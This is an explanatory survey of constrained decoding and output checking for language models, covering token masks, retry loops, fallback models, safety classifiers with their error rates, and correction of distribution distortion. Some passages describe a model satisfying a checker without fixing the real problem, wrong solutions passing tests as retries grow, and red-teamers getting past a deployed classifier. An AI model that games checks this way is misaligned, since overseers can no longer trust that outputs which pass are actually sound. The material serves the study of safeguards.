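TypeScript assigns each value a type, such as number or text, and its compiler rejects programs that use a value of the wrong type. Mündler and colleagues built a mask that enforces these rules. In one of their examples, the program so far ends with `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` requires text and `num` is a number. Their completion engine searches for operations that would turn the number into text, and finds that the program can continue with `.toString()`. An ordinary type checker can't serve as the engine because it only checks complete programs. Without the mask, the model CodeLlama 34B passed the number directly, and the program did not compile.

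In tests on models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, an average of 94% of the compilation errors in unconstrained code were type errors and 6% were syntax errors, so a mask based on grammar alone could have prevented few of them. When models wrote new programs or translated existing ones, the type mask reduced compilation errors by more than half. The number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that this approach deliberately gives up completeness, so it can exclude some valid programs.

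Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDecode*, applied masking to errors that can crash a program written in C or make it behave unpredictably. Consider these two lines:

`int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));`
`*x = 16 / num;`

The first line requests memory, and the request may fail and leave `x` pointing nowhere. The second line uses `x` without checking for that failure and divides by `num`, which may be zero. No later code can repair either mistake. To exclude these mistakes, the engine has to track which values are possible at each point in the program. It translates the unfinished program into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver.

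The team tested this on 77 programming tasks with CodeLlama-13B. In one case, the model checked that a list existed before reading from it. When the researchers deleted the check, the mask blocked the token that would have begun the read. They illustrated the effect on safety with such examples but gave no overall rate of safe programs, so the test mainly shows the method's drawbacks.

The solver failed to answer within five seconds in 21.7% to 25.4% of checks, depending on how randomly the software drew tokens. An engine can treat a timeout as a rejection, which keeps the guarantee but may exclude good programs. Maghera and colleagues instead treated timeouts as acceptances and relied on later checks to catch mistakes. The solver could often decide once the model had finished the statement, but their software could not go back and replace earlier tokens, so a late rejection left it stuck.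 This happened in almost all cases where the model wrote an asterisk to start reading through a pointer but had no pointer it could safely use, whereas an exact engine would have excluded the asterisk.

### Why a mask cannot guarantee harmlessness

An unfinished program gives too little information to check many security rules. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives the example of a program that has received untrusted input but has not yet cleaned it. A later line may clean the input, so it is too early to call the program insecure. A mask could still enforce a rule about order, such as "clean the input before using it in a database query", if the engine can recognize both operations.

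Harmlessness is harder to enforce because no exact checker exists, even for finished text, and because almost any beginning has some harmless completion. For example, "To open this lock without a key," could continue with "call a locksmith". So even with a perfect checker, a mask that blocked only beginnings with no harmless completion would allow nearly everything until the harmful detail was about to appear. A stricter mask would need estimates of where the text was heading, which can be wrong.

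A mask can guarantee that a command is well formed, but not that it is harmless. For example, it can ensure that an agent's call to `get_order_details` contains an order number in the right format, but that number may belong to another customer. If the shop's software has a list of the verified customer's orders, the mask can restrict the call to that list. Someone first has to turn the safety rule into a list, a pattern or another form that the masking engine can compute.

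Word bans also control form rather than meaning. An automaton can exclude the word "refund" exactly, even if the model would spell it with two tokens, `ref` and `und`, but the agent can still promise to send the customer's money back. Banning "money back" as well blocks one more phrase but leaves other paraphrases available.

### Running out of tokens

Most masks allow a token if any valid completion could follow, however long. Dang and colleagues point out that a model could keep opening braces in JSON, a common format for structured data, and the mask would allow each one. Once the model has too few tokens left to close the braces before it reaches its token limit, the output can no longer be valid.

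Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that an output cut off at the token limit may not match the schema. In OpenAI's older JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular schema, a model may keep producing whitespace until it reaches the limit if the developer forgets to ask for JSON in the prompt. In *OpenAI structured outputs*, the software developer Willison quotes a comment that failures under these constraints are rarer but more costly, since the user waits for the model to reach the limit and pays for all the useless tokens.

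In June 2026, Dang and colleagues published a method for completing the output within the token limit when a finite automaton can represent the rules. Before generation starts, their software works backward from the token limit. For each number of remaining tokens, it records the states from which the automaton can still finish in time. At each step, the mask allows only tokens that lead to one of these states. For example, if three braces are open, three tokens remain and each closing brace takes one token, the model can only close braces.

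The method was tested on 1,000 function-call requests, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a budget of 128 tokens. The software drew 4 or 16 candidates at a time.

| Measure | Ordinary mask | Mask based on the remaining budget |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs, JSON format | 95.3–95.4% | 100% |
| Valid outputs, Python-like format | 98.1–99.2% | 100% |
| Running time compared with no mask | 1.08 times | 1.10 times |

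The guarantee adds very little time, but an output that finishes within the budget is not necessarily correct. On a separate test of SQL queries, the new mask produced correct results 59.0% of the time with a single candidate, slightly less than the ordinary mask's 59.8%. With eight candidates, it scored higher than the ordinary mask, 69.0% to 67.2%.

### Formats that leave no way to refuse

A mask that permits only two tool names also forces the agent to call one of them. If a customer asks about opening hours, the agent still has to try to identify her, unless the developer adds an ordinary reply as a third option. Similarly, if a strict mask permits only completed forms, the model can write a refusal such as "I can't help with that" only inside one of the form's fields.

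Anthropic and OpenAI both allow safety refusals to depart from the required schema. In Anthropic's service, a refusal has the stop reason "refusal" but the status code of a successful request. Anthropic also includes the policy category behind the refusal, and warns that resending the request to the same model usually brings another refusal. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. In both services, the developer's code has to check for a refusal before it reads the output as data. Developers who mask tokens themselves in an open-weight model have to write a grammar that allows refusals.

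These exceptions cover safety refusals, but not cases where the model lacks the information it needs. If a schema requires an order number and the customer hasn't given one, the model may invent a number that fits. OpenAI warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may make up values when the input is unrelated to the schema. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a set sentence in such cases. The schema must also allow that answer. OpenAI requires the model to fill in every field, but a developer can allow a field to contain "null", meaning no value.

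The mask may also cover only part of what the model writes. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the model's final output, so that the model can reason freely before it answers in the required format. A word that the format excludes from the answer can therefore still appear in the reasoning.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and predict a token for every blank at once, instead of writing from left to right. The software keeps some of these predictions, usually the most confident ones, turns the rest back into blanks and repeats the process. In each round, the model predicts each token independently of the others.

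Masking each position separately therefore fails. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives a small example in which the output must be a valid number of two characters. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, so a period is possible in either position. But if the software draws each character separately, it can draw a period twice and produce `..`, which is not a number.

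Their method, published in July 2026, fills the whole row together. For each position and each state of a finite automaton, it computes the total probability of all valid ways to fill the rest of the row. It then draws a path through the automaton in proportion to these totals, so every complete draft follows the rule. A simple version more than doubled the running time. A faster version, which repeatedly divides the row in half and processes the halves in parallel, added only 4%.

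Dang and Ermon tested the method on function calls from the live part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. With JSON output, the constraint raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the software always chose the most likely tokens. When the software drew tokens at random, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 69.0%. Only 31.2% of the random outputs had a valid format without the constraint, so it had far more errors to prevent.

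Two of their puzzles show how much the results depend on which rules the automaton enforces. In Countdown, the model must combine three given numbers to reach a target number. The automaton enforced correct arithmetic and the right final result, which together make up the entire task, and Dream-7B's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 100%. In a small version of Sudoku, the automaton enforced only the layout and the digits already filled in, because enforcing the full rules would have required an exponentially larger automaton. Accuracy rose from 36.4% to 92.4%, and the remaining answers were well-formed but wrong.

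*LLMs + Security = Trouble* argues that diffusion models suit security rules better because they produce a complete draft of the program that can be checked during generation. This would avoid having to judge unfinished code, but the rule would still need an exact checker. Dang and Ermon's guarantee covers only finite automata, which can't express many security rules. Existing methods for context-free grammars draw tokens and then check whether the draft is still acceptable, and they may not find an acceptable draft within a fixed number of attempts.

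## Rejecting finished outputs and trying again

In rejection with retry, the software releases a finished output if it passes the check, and otherwise discards it and prompts the model again. After a fixed number of failures, the software uses a fallback, such as a standard apology or a transfer to a human employee.

Developers can reject finished outputs from any commercial model because the method needs no access to token probabilities. OpenAI can return moderation scores, which estimate whether a text is harmful, along with the text. The model still generates normally, and OpenAI tells developers to review the scores before showing the text to a user or acting on it. The developer's own code has to discard any rejected text and ask again.

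### What the checker can examine

Rejection can enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished output. A masking engine has to determine whether an unfinished text can still become a permitted one, and for many rules no algorithm can do this.

For computer code, the checker can be an ordinary compiler or a set of tests that run the program and check its results. For a reply to a customer, it can be a second language model that compares the reply with the shop's policy. A checker can also test things that can't be known until the output is finished, such as whether an order summary has left out an item. Slow checks are more practical here than in a mask because they run once per output instead of at every token.

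### The number of attempts

With an exact checker, the loop never releases a bad output, but it may need many attempts to find a good one. Let p be the share of outputs that pass, and suppose that each attempt is an independent draw. The average number of attempts is then

1·p + 2·(1 − p)p + 3·(1 − p)²p + … = 1/p,

and the chance that all of the first k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. If 80% of outputs pass, the loop needs 1.25 attempts on average, and three attempts in a row fail for only 0.8% of requests.

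The number of attempts needed rises steeply when few outputs pass. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write test files for the database engine SQLite. Only 2 of 500 outputs (0.4%) followed the required grammar, which included, among other things, a timeout setting in the header. At that rate, a valid file takes 250 attempts on average. A developer who allowed 250 attempts would still have no valid file 37% of the time, and would need about 1,150 attempts to reduce that to 1%.

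A mask would make every finished file follow the grammar on the first attempt, but rejection preserves the model's relative probabilities among the files it releases. Some samplers preserve them with fewer attempts.

Retrying works especially badly for long outputs. Suppose each sentence in a report has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others. A 50-sentence report then passes 61% of the time, but a 500-sentence report passes only 0.7% of the time and takes about 150 attempts on average. If the rule applies to each sentence separately, the software can check and regenerate one sentence at a time, which adds only about 1% to the amount of text generated. It can't do this with a rule about the report as a whole.

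### Retry limits and fallbacks

Retries may never succeed, so software needs to limit them. HexDocs' *Handling Stop Reasons* describes such a limit in a library that lets other programs run Claude Code. When the agent uses up its retries for structured output, the library reports a separate error, `error_max_structured_output_retries`, so the calling program can tell a failed run from a finished answer.

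After reaching the limit, the software can try a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how developers can name up to three other models, which the service tries in order when a safety classifier declines a request. If they all decline, the developer receives the last model's refusal. The service doesn't try the fallback models when the first model's server is overloaded or the model hits a rate limit, and if a fallback model is overloaded, the refusal stands. Developers can also let Anthropic choose the fallback according to the type of risk, but some types have no fallback.

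A fallback differs from sampling again from the same model because both the model and its safeguards change. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to that model's capability, so a request that is too risky for a strong model may be acceptable for a weaker one. For about an hour, the service also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the model that answered, which avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail again.

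Anthropic's consumer app switches models by default when it flags a message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users can turn this off. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and users can edit the message and retry, or send it unchanged to a less capable model.

### When the checker makes mistakes

For a fallible checker with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, let b be the share of candidates that are bad. If attempts are independent, each one has three possible results:

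- The loop releases a bad output, with probability bm.
- The loop releases a good output, with probability (1 − b)(1 − f).
- The loop releases nothing, with probability r = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f.

To release a bad output on the third attempt, for example, the loop must first release nothing twice, which has probability r². The chance of releasing a bad output within k attempts is therefore

bm(1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹) = bm(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r).

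With no limit, rᵏ shrinks to zero. Since 1 − r is the chance that an attempt releases anything, the bad share of released outputs is

bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

The table applies this to a checker that misses 5% of bad outputs and refuses 1% of good ones.

| Bad candidates | Attempts allowed | Releases a bad output | Releases a good output | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.0% | 79.2% | 19.8% |
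| 20% | No limit | 1.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| 99% | 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 94.1% |
| 99% | 10 | 38.2% | 7.6% | 54.2% |
| 99% | No limit | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

With a checker that stops 19 out of 20 bad outputs, retrying works very well when 20% of candidates are bad. It replaces almost all failed first attempts with good outputs and raises the chance of releasing a bad one by only about a quarter of a percentage point. When 99% of candidates are bad, retrying with the same checker releases a bad output five times out of six.

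The difference comes from the odds of bad to good outputs, which the checker multiplies by m/(1 − f), here about 1/20. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 1 to 79, but odds of 99 to 1 become 5 to 1. A retry limit doesn't change the odds among released outputs. It only makes the loop more likely to release nothing, which is better when most of what would pass is bad. To get the bad share down to 1% in the second case without a limit, the checker could miss only about one bad output in 10,000.

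The value of another attempt also depends on what a bad output costs. If a good output is worth 1 and a bad one costs c, another attempt is worthwhile, ignoring computation, when

c < (1 − b)(1 − f)/(bm).

In the first case, the attempt is worthwhile even if the harm from a bad output is almost 79 times the benefit of a good one. In the second, it is worthwhile only if the harm is less than a fifth of the benefit.

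A retry limit offers little protection if users can restart the loop by sending the request again. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for refusals in three categories, including biology, even when the model has produced no output. It chose these categories because it measures few false alarms in them, so honest users should rarely pay for a mistaken refusal. Refused requests also count toward a customer's rate limit.

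### Requests that keep producing bad outputs

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being bad, whatever happened before. In practice, some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that a model always answers four-fifths of requests well and always answers the rest badly. As in the first case above, 20% of its first answers are bad, and with one attempt the checker lets through 1%. But retrying can't help with the hard requests, because every new answer is also bad. With ten attempts, the loop releases a bad answer for 8% of all requests. With no limit, it does so for 20%, far above the 1.2% that the formula gives.

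A rejection is therefore evidence that the request is hard. In this example, a request that has been rejected once has a 96% chance of being one of the hard ones. A second attempt then has a 4.0% chance of releasing a good answer and a 4.8% chance of releasing a bad one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had each model generate at least 200 solutions to every task in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks that come with a few tests each. The original tests were the checker, and an extended version of HumanEval with many more tests determined whether a solution that passed was actually correct.

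When the models were allowed more attempts, a larger share of the solutions that passed were wrong. Attempts at the same task were independent, and the increase came from how difficulty was distributed across tasks. Most tasks were either easy or hard. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts went mainly to hard tasks, where wrong solutions were more likely to pass.

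Stroebl and colleagues then counted each correct solution as a gain of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong solution that passed. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, even though they treated computation as free. When the penalty was high enough, making no attempt was best. The share of wrong solutions rose sharply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

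They also found that even with unlimited retries, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing solutions that are correct. For several weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. All these models are now old, and few of these tasks would be hard for current ones. The argument still applies to any set of requests that includes some the model can rarely answer well.

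Independence can also fail in a way that makes retrying safer. Suppose the checker misses every bad answer to 5% of requests and catches every bad answer to the rest. In the second case above, the chance of releasing a bad output would then stay near 5% with any number of attempts, instead of rising to 83%. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns about resending refused requests to the same model, which suggests that the checker's verdicts on a single request are related.

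The formula therefore can't predict a real system's results from average error rates alone. A developer would have to run the whole loop on realistic requests and count the bad outputs released after one attempt, two attempts and so on.

### Selecting for outputs that pass

Stroebl and colleagues distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate separately, from ranking, which picks the best of several. When verification rejects an output, the model can try again with or without being shown why its last attempt failed. Each method selects for whatever the checker measures, which may differ from what the developer wants.

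In blind resampling, the model gets the same request each time and doesn't adapt to the checker, but the bad outputs that pass are the ones with errors the checker doesn't test for. In one HumanEval task, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One solution also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones. Solutions that passed only the original tests also tended to be worse at things neither set of tests measured, such as following the requested naming style.

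Showing the model why its output was rejected makes the next attempt depend on the last one. This can make a good output much more likely, for example when a compiler reports the line that contains an error. It can also lead the model to satisfy the checker without fixing the problem. Suppose a shop requires any reply about refunds to state the 30-day return period, but the checker looks only for the words "30 days". If the software reports that these words are missing, the model may add "We will respond within 30 days", which passes but doesn't tell the customer about the return period.

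In the formula, a complaint can reduce the share of bad candidates, b, but raise the miss rate, m. Suppose it halves b from 20% to 10%, but the remaining bad outputs are so well suited to passing the checker that m rises from 5% to 20%. With false alarms still at 1%, the bad share of outputs released at that attempt rises from 1.2% to 2.2%, even though the model is writing fewer bad outputs. These numbers are illustrative, and the actual effect depends on how closely the complaint matches the real problem. A complaint about a failed action can also change an agent's next actions as well as the text it rewrites.

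In best-of-several selection, the model writes several candidates and a ranker picks the one with the highest score. The ranker picks a winner even if every candidate is bad, unless the software also requires a minimum score. The winner is likely to be better than average, but the ranker is also likely to have overrated it. If quality and scoring error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score is error. Generating more candidates gives the ranker more good outputs to choose from, but also more overrated ones.

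According to Stroebl and colleagues, a known limitation of ranking is that results stop improving as the number of candidates grows. They also cite earlier research in which optimizing for a learned score could reduce true performance. A second, different checker can help with all of these methods because an output must then pass both, but it helps less if the two checkers tend to miss the same bad outputs.

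### Error rates of a deployed classifier

Anthropic has published measurements of classifiers that stop its models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This version evaluates each reply together with the user's request, because a reply such as "yes, twice that amount" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

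The system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computed while generating the text. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. This made the system about 40 times cheaper to run than an earlier version that used a single large classifier on all traffic.

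In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that. It could be lower, since some of the flagged queries may have deserved a refusal.

The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a test of the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get harmful information. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers note that this figure may be too low, because they counted an attempt as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point. The miss rate among harmful outputs was also higher than 1.4% if some of the attempts would have failed without the probe.

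Even these low rates would not make unlimited retries safe. With m = 1.4%, f = 0.1% and 99% of candidates bad, the formula gives 58% of accepted outputs as bad. The calculation again assumes independent attempts, and Anthropic's system doesn't retry without limit.

Adding an external classifier to the probe reduced the success rate further. The probe and the external classifier made less closely related errors than two external classifiers did, which probably explains why the combination worked well. In a separate test of the full system, people made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one method that got detailed answers to most of the eight target questions, but none that worked for all eight.

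False alarm rates can be much higher for particular users than the average. Anthropic's earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reported false alarms on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. A chemist could therefore get many more refusals than the average user, and retrying won't help if the subject of the question causes the false alarms. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the researchers attributed the mistakes mainly to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry.

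### Text the user has already seen

In the methods described so far, the software holds back each output until it has been checked. A service that streams its replies can instead delay the text briefly, check it as it appears, or show it immediately and try to withdraw it later.

Holding back one chunk at a time, as AWS does by default, shortens the wait, but the user has already read a chunk by the time a later one changes its meaning. For example, "You can return the camera" might pass the check, but the user might never see the condition that makes it true.

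OpenAI warns that partial outputs may be harder to evaluate, and its moderation scores arrive only after the model has generated the full output. An application that streams text and relies on these scores will therefore have shown the whole reply before it gets them.

Cunningham and colleagues designed their probe to score text as the model writes it, but their training data labeled whole exchanges as harmful or harmless. If two exchanges began identically and only one became harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% on the shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore gave most of the weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score was highest, so that a harmless beginning had almost no effect on training.

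Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely, since a single flag ends the reply. A checker with a 0.01% false-alarm rate at each of 100 independent checks would stop about 1% of harmless replies. In practice, scores at neighboring tokens are related, but one odd token could still cause a false alarm. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and used a similar running average in operation. The probe therefore stops a reply only after consistent evidence of harm, so some harmful text may appear first.

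Other services show text first and check it in the background. AWS's asynchronous mode sends chunks to the user without delay and blocks only those that come after it finds a problem. It can't mask sensitive information such as personal details, presumably because the user may have the text before the scan finishes. When Microsoft (2023) introduced a similar option, it warned that users might receive harmful passages that immediate filtering would have caught, and at first limited the option to approved customers.

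When a classifier stops a reply midway, Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output, although the user may already have read it. Developers must also remove or rephrase the message that led to the refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

When a fallback model takes over on Anthropic's service and the developer isn't streaming, the service drops the partial text from the rejected attempt and the fallback model starts from the beginning. If the developer is streaming, the text already sent remains valid, and the fallback model continues from it. The user then gets a single reply without a visible restart, but the fallback model has to build on text from the rejected attempt.

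## How masking and rejection change the odds among permitted outputs

With an exact checker, masking and rejection both release only permitted outputs, but often in very different proportions. Rejection keeps the model's own odds. Let P(x) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes output x, and let p be the total probability of all permitted outputs. The loop releases a permitted x on the first attempt with probability P(x), on the second with probability (1 − p)P(x), and so on. These add up to

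P(x)/p.

Rejection divides the probability of every permitted output by the same number, so an output that was twice as likely as another still is. The result is the model's own distribution restricted to permitted outputs. Masking generally gives a different distribution, because it rescales the probabilities one token at a time.

### An example with two openings

Suppose a model begins its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Each opening has one permitted completion, which the model would write 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

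Without constraints, the model writes the permitted A output 0.9% of the time and the permitted B output 9% of the time. The other 90.1% of its outputs break the rule. Rejection therefore releases the A output with probability 0.9/9.9, or about 9%, and needs about 10 attempts per released output. Masking needs only one attempt, but it releases the A output 90% of the time. The mask allows both openings because each can still lead to a permitted output, so the model starts with A as often as it did without constraints. After A, the mask removes the completions that break the rule, which have 99% of the probability, and leaves only the permitted one.

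This happens even without random sampling. Software that always picks the most likely allowed token would choose A every time, although the model is ten times as likely to write the B output as the A output.

This can matter for safety. Suppose a shop's agent must not promise refunds after 30 days, and the developer enforces this by banning the word "refund". Let A be "Good news!" and B be "Unfortunately,". After "Good news!", the model nearly always promises a refund using the word "refund", but 1% of the time it writes "we'll send your money back" instead. After "Unfortunately,", it usually explains that the return period has ended. With rejection, about 91% of released replies explain the deadline. With masking, 90% promise the money back in other words, because masking lets the agent begin with "Good news!" and only then blocks the banned word.

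With rejection, repeated failed attempts reveal this kind of conflict. Masking hides it unless the software logs how much probability the mask removes at each token and treats a figure like 99% as a warning.

Masking can also raise the probability of an output that the model doesn't favor. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rule permits 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 equally likely outputs. Rejection releases 00000 one time in 17. Masking releases it half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces every later digit to be 0.

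### Future validity

To restore the model's odds, the software needs to know more than whether a token can lead to a permitted output. It needs the token's future validity, which is the probability that the model, left unconstrained after writing that token, would complete a permitted output. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v and Φ(v) is the token's future validity, the corrected probability is

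q*(v) = p(v)Φ(v) / Σ p(w)Φ(w), where the sum runs over all allowed tokens w.

In the example, A has weight 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B has weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives A a probability of about 9%, the same as under rejection. Ordinary masking uses the same formula with every Φ set to 1.

Alpay and Senturk proved that a masked step matches the model's restricted distribution if and only if future validity is the same for all allowed tokens. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition. Future validity can be low, as long as it is equal across those tokens. If the model would complete a permitted output only 1% of the time after either of two allowed openings, rejection would need 100 attempts on average, while masking would give the same odds in one attempt.

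### How large the distortion can be

In May 2026, Nie and colleagues measured the gap as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each output. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. In the example with two openings, it is 0.81.

In one test, Qwen3-8B had to write a string of balanced brackets, at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep. There are 988 such strings, including the empty one. From 5,000 samples, the researchers estimated a distance of 0.996 between the distribution masking produces and the model's own distribution restricted to those strings.

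That number is less alarming than it looks, because Qwen3-8B almost never writes a bare string of brackets. A follow-up analysis put the probability at about 1.4 in 100 million, nearly all of it for the empty string. Exact rejection would therefore need about 70 million attempts to return an output that was almost certainly blank, so someone who wanted brackets would prefer the masked output.

The second test is closer to ordinary use. The researchers defined four small JSON languages with 3 to 24 permitted strings each. They read Qwen3-8B's probabilities at every point where a permitted string could continue, so they could compute both distributions exactly. The distances between the two ranged from 0.174 to 0.681. In one language, masking gave 43.8% of the probability to strings of a type that should have had 1.7%. In another, which had a status field with three possible values, "error"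 appeared in 26.8% of 10,000 masked outputs, compared with 8.8% in the model's restricted distribution. The distortion persisted when the researchers reworded the prompts, with a distance of at least 0.119 in all 12 combinations of language and wording.

Weighting the tokens by their exact future validity eliminated the gap in all these JSON languages, and in a fifth with 2,000 strings. This was feasible because the lists were short. For context-free grammars in general, Nie and colleagues proved that computing future validity is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof uses a model that picks every symbol with equal probability. The future validity of a first symbol is then the number of permitted strings of a given length that start with it, divided by the number of all strings of that length that start with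 it. Computing this for each symbol would therefore make it possible to count the permitted strings, which is already known to be #P-hard. Masking only requires checking whether at least one permitted completion exists, which is much easier.

Even with a finite automaton, the computation is hard for a real language model because the probability of each later token depends on all the text before it. Estimates are possible, but they can be inaccurate or require a lot of computation. Nie and colleagues tried several on the bracket task with a toy model. Masking was 0.418 from the target. Looking one token ahead reduced this distance to 0.359 with almost no extra computation, but it increased the distance in three of four JSON languages. Generating eight trial continuations for each candidate token reduced the distance on the bracket task to 0.018, but required about 86 extra model runs per token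 written.

### Samplers that learn from earlier outputs

Several methods use information from earlier outputs to correct the odds. Park and colleagues introduced one, grammar-aligned decoding, in 2024. It begins as ordinary masking, assuming that every permitted token has a probability of 1 of leading to a valid output. As the model writes, the software records how much probability the mask removes at each position and lowers its estimates for the tokens that led there. It uses the new estimates for the next output.

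In the example with two openings, if the first output starts with A, the software finds that 99% of what follows A is forbidden and lowers its estimate of A's future validity to 0.01. Its estimate for B is still 1, so A's probability drops from 90% to 8.3%, close to the correct 9.1%. But if the first output starts with B, the software lowers only B's estimate, to 0.9, and A's probability rises to 90.9%. The estimates become exact once the software has seen both openings.

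Real grammars have far more branches. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the method must discover each error before removing it, and that the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with output length. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that after 100 SQLite test files, the method's outputs were further from the target distribution than those from ordinary masking.

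Their own method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, which moves step by step from one permitted output to another. The software first generates an output x with a mask. It then keeps part of x, possibly nothing, and regenerates the rest with the mask to get a candidate y. It replaces x with y with probability

min(1, P(y)·q(x | y) / (P(x)·q(y | x))),

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current output is x. After a fixed number of steps, the software releases the current output. The total probability of permitted outputs, which is usually impossible to compute, cancels out of the ratio.

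Suppose that, in the example, the software regenerates the whole output at each step. It always accepts a move from A to B, but accepts a move from B to A only one time in 90. The probability of A falls from 90% to 34% after ten steps and to 12% after 30. Plain rejection is better here, since it gives exactly the right odds in about ten attempts. The chain is more useful when permitted outputs are very rare, because it has a permitted output from the start and each step brings the odds closer to the right ones. On benchmark tasks, ten steps of this version reduced the estimated divergence from the target to about a fifth of masking's.

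Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, made rejection itself more efficient. Their method, CARS, works as follows.

1. The model writes a complete output without a mask.
2. The software releases the output if it is permitted.
3. At each position up to the first error, a masking engine lists every next token that would have made a permitted ending impossible. The software records all of these beginnings, including those the model didn't choose.
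4. The software removes the recorded beginnings from the model's distribution, rescales the rest and draws the next output from it.

CARS always gives the correct odds because it removes only outputs that the checker would have rejected. Grammar-aligned decoding lacks this guarantee because it releases masked outputs while its estimates are still wrong.

Parys and colleagues illustrate the gain with a grammar for sums of the digits 0 and 1. If the model writes `0++`, an older method that records only this error removes 9% of the model's probability. CARS also records every other forbidden first token and every forbidden token after `0`, which removes nearly 64%. In the example with two openings, if the checker can detect a forbidden continuation as soon as it begins, CARS needs about two attempts for the first output and soon only one for each later output.

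When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated molecules in a standard notation, CARS needed an average of 183 attempts to find 100 valid ones, compared with 793 for plain rejection. CARS helps less when invalid outputs don't share a beginning. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, for example, each failed output rules out only one of a huge number of ways to write the first 19 tokens. In one SQLite test, CARS did not produce 100 valid files within 2,000 attempts.

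### Rules that depend on what an agent has observed

Whether an agent's action is permitted can depend on the result of an earlier one. CARS can handle this if the software treats the full record of actions and observations as the text so far, but it then has to learn which actions aren't permitted separately for each history. For example, an agent may end up with the same options whether it reads an order before or after authenticating a customer, but CARS stores the two histories as different beginnings.

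*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) groups an agent's histories by the facts that determine which continuations are permitted, such as whether the customer has authenticated and how many steps remain. When the software proves that a continuation cannot succeed from one such state, it excludes that continuation after every history in the same state. It updates the list of exclusions only between attempts. The researchers proved that the released runs are then independent draws from exactly the agent's distribution restricted to permitted runs.

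One test used a simulated refund process with up to six actions. A permitted run had to authenticate the customer, read the record, confirm who owned the order and issue exactly one refund. Only 60 runs qualified, with a total probability of about 0.3%. The method's computed distribution matched the target to about 16 decimal places. A mask that excluded every action certain to lead to failure produced a distribution 0.742 from the target. When Qwen2.5 models chose the actions, the mask's distance ranged from 0.359 to 0.967 in the eight settings where permitted runs were rarest.

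Ordinary CARS needed about 6% fewer sampling steps than the new method when both had the same observations and update rule. With Qwen models choosing the actions, the ratio between the two was 0.99 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.08), so there was no clear difference. The researchers withdrew an earlier claim of an advantage, which was based on comparing their method with a weaker version of CARS. Their method's computation can also grow exponentially with the number of steps, because the model's probabilities may differ for every history even when the rules are the same.

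Sharing lessons across groups that are too broad can make the software exclude permitted runs. Shihab and colleagues proved that the resulting total variation distance equals the share of permitted probability that the software wrongly excluded. In the example with two openings, wrongly excluding the A output would introduce an error of about 9%, which is A's share of the permitted probability. When the researchers left the ownership check out of the state description, the software excluded every permitted run.

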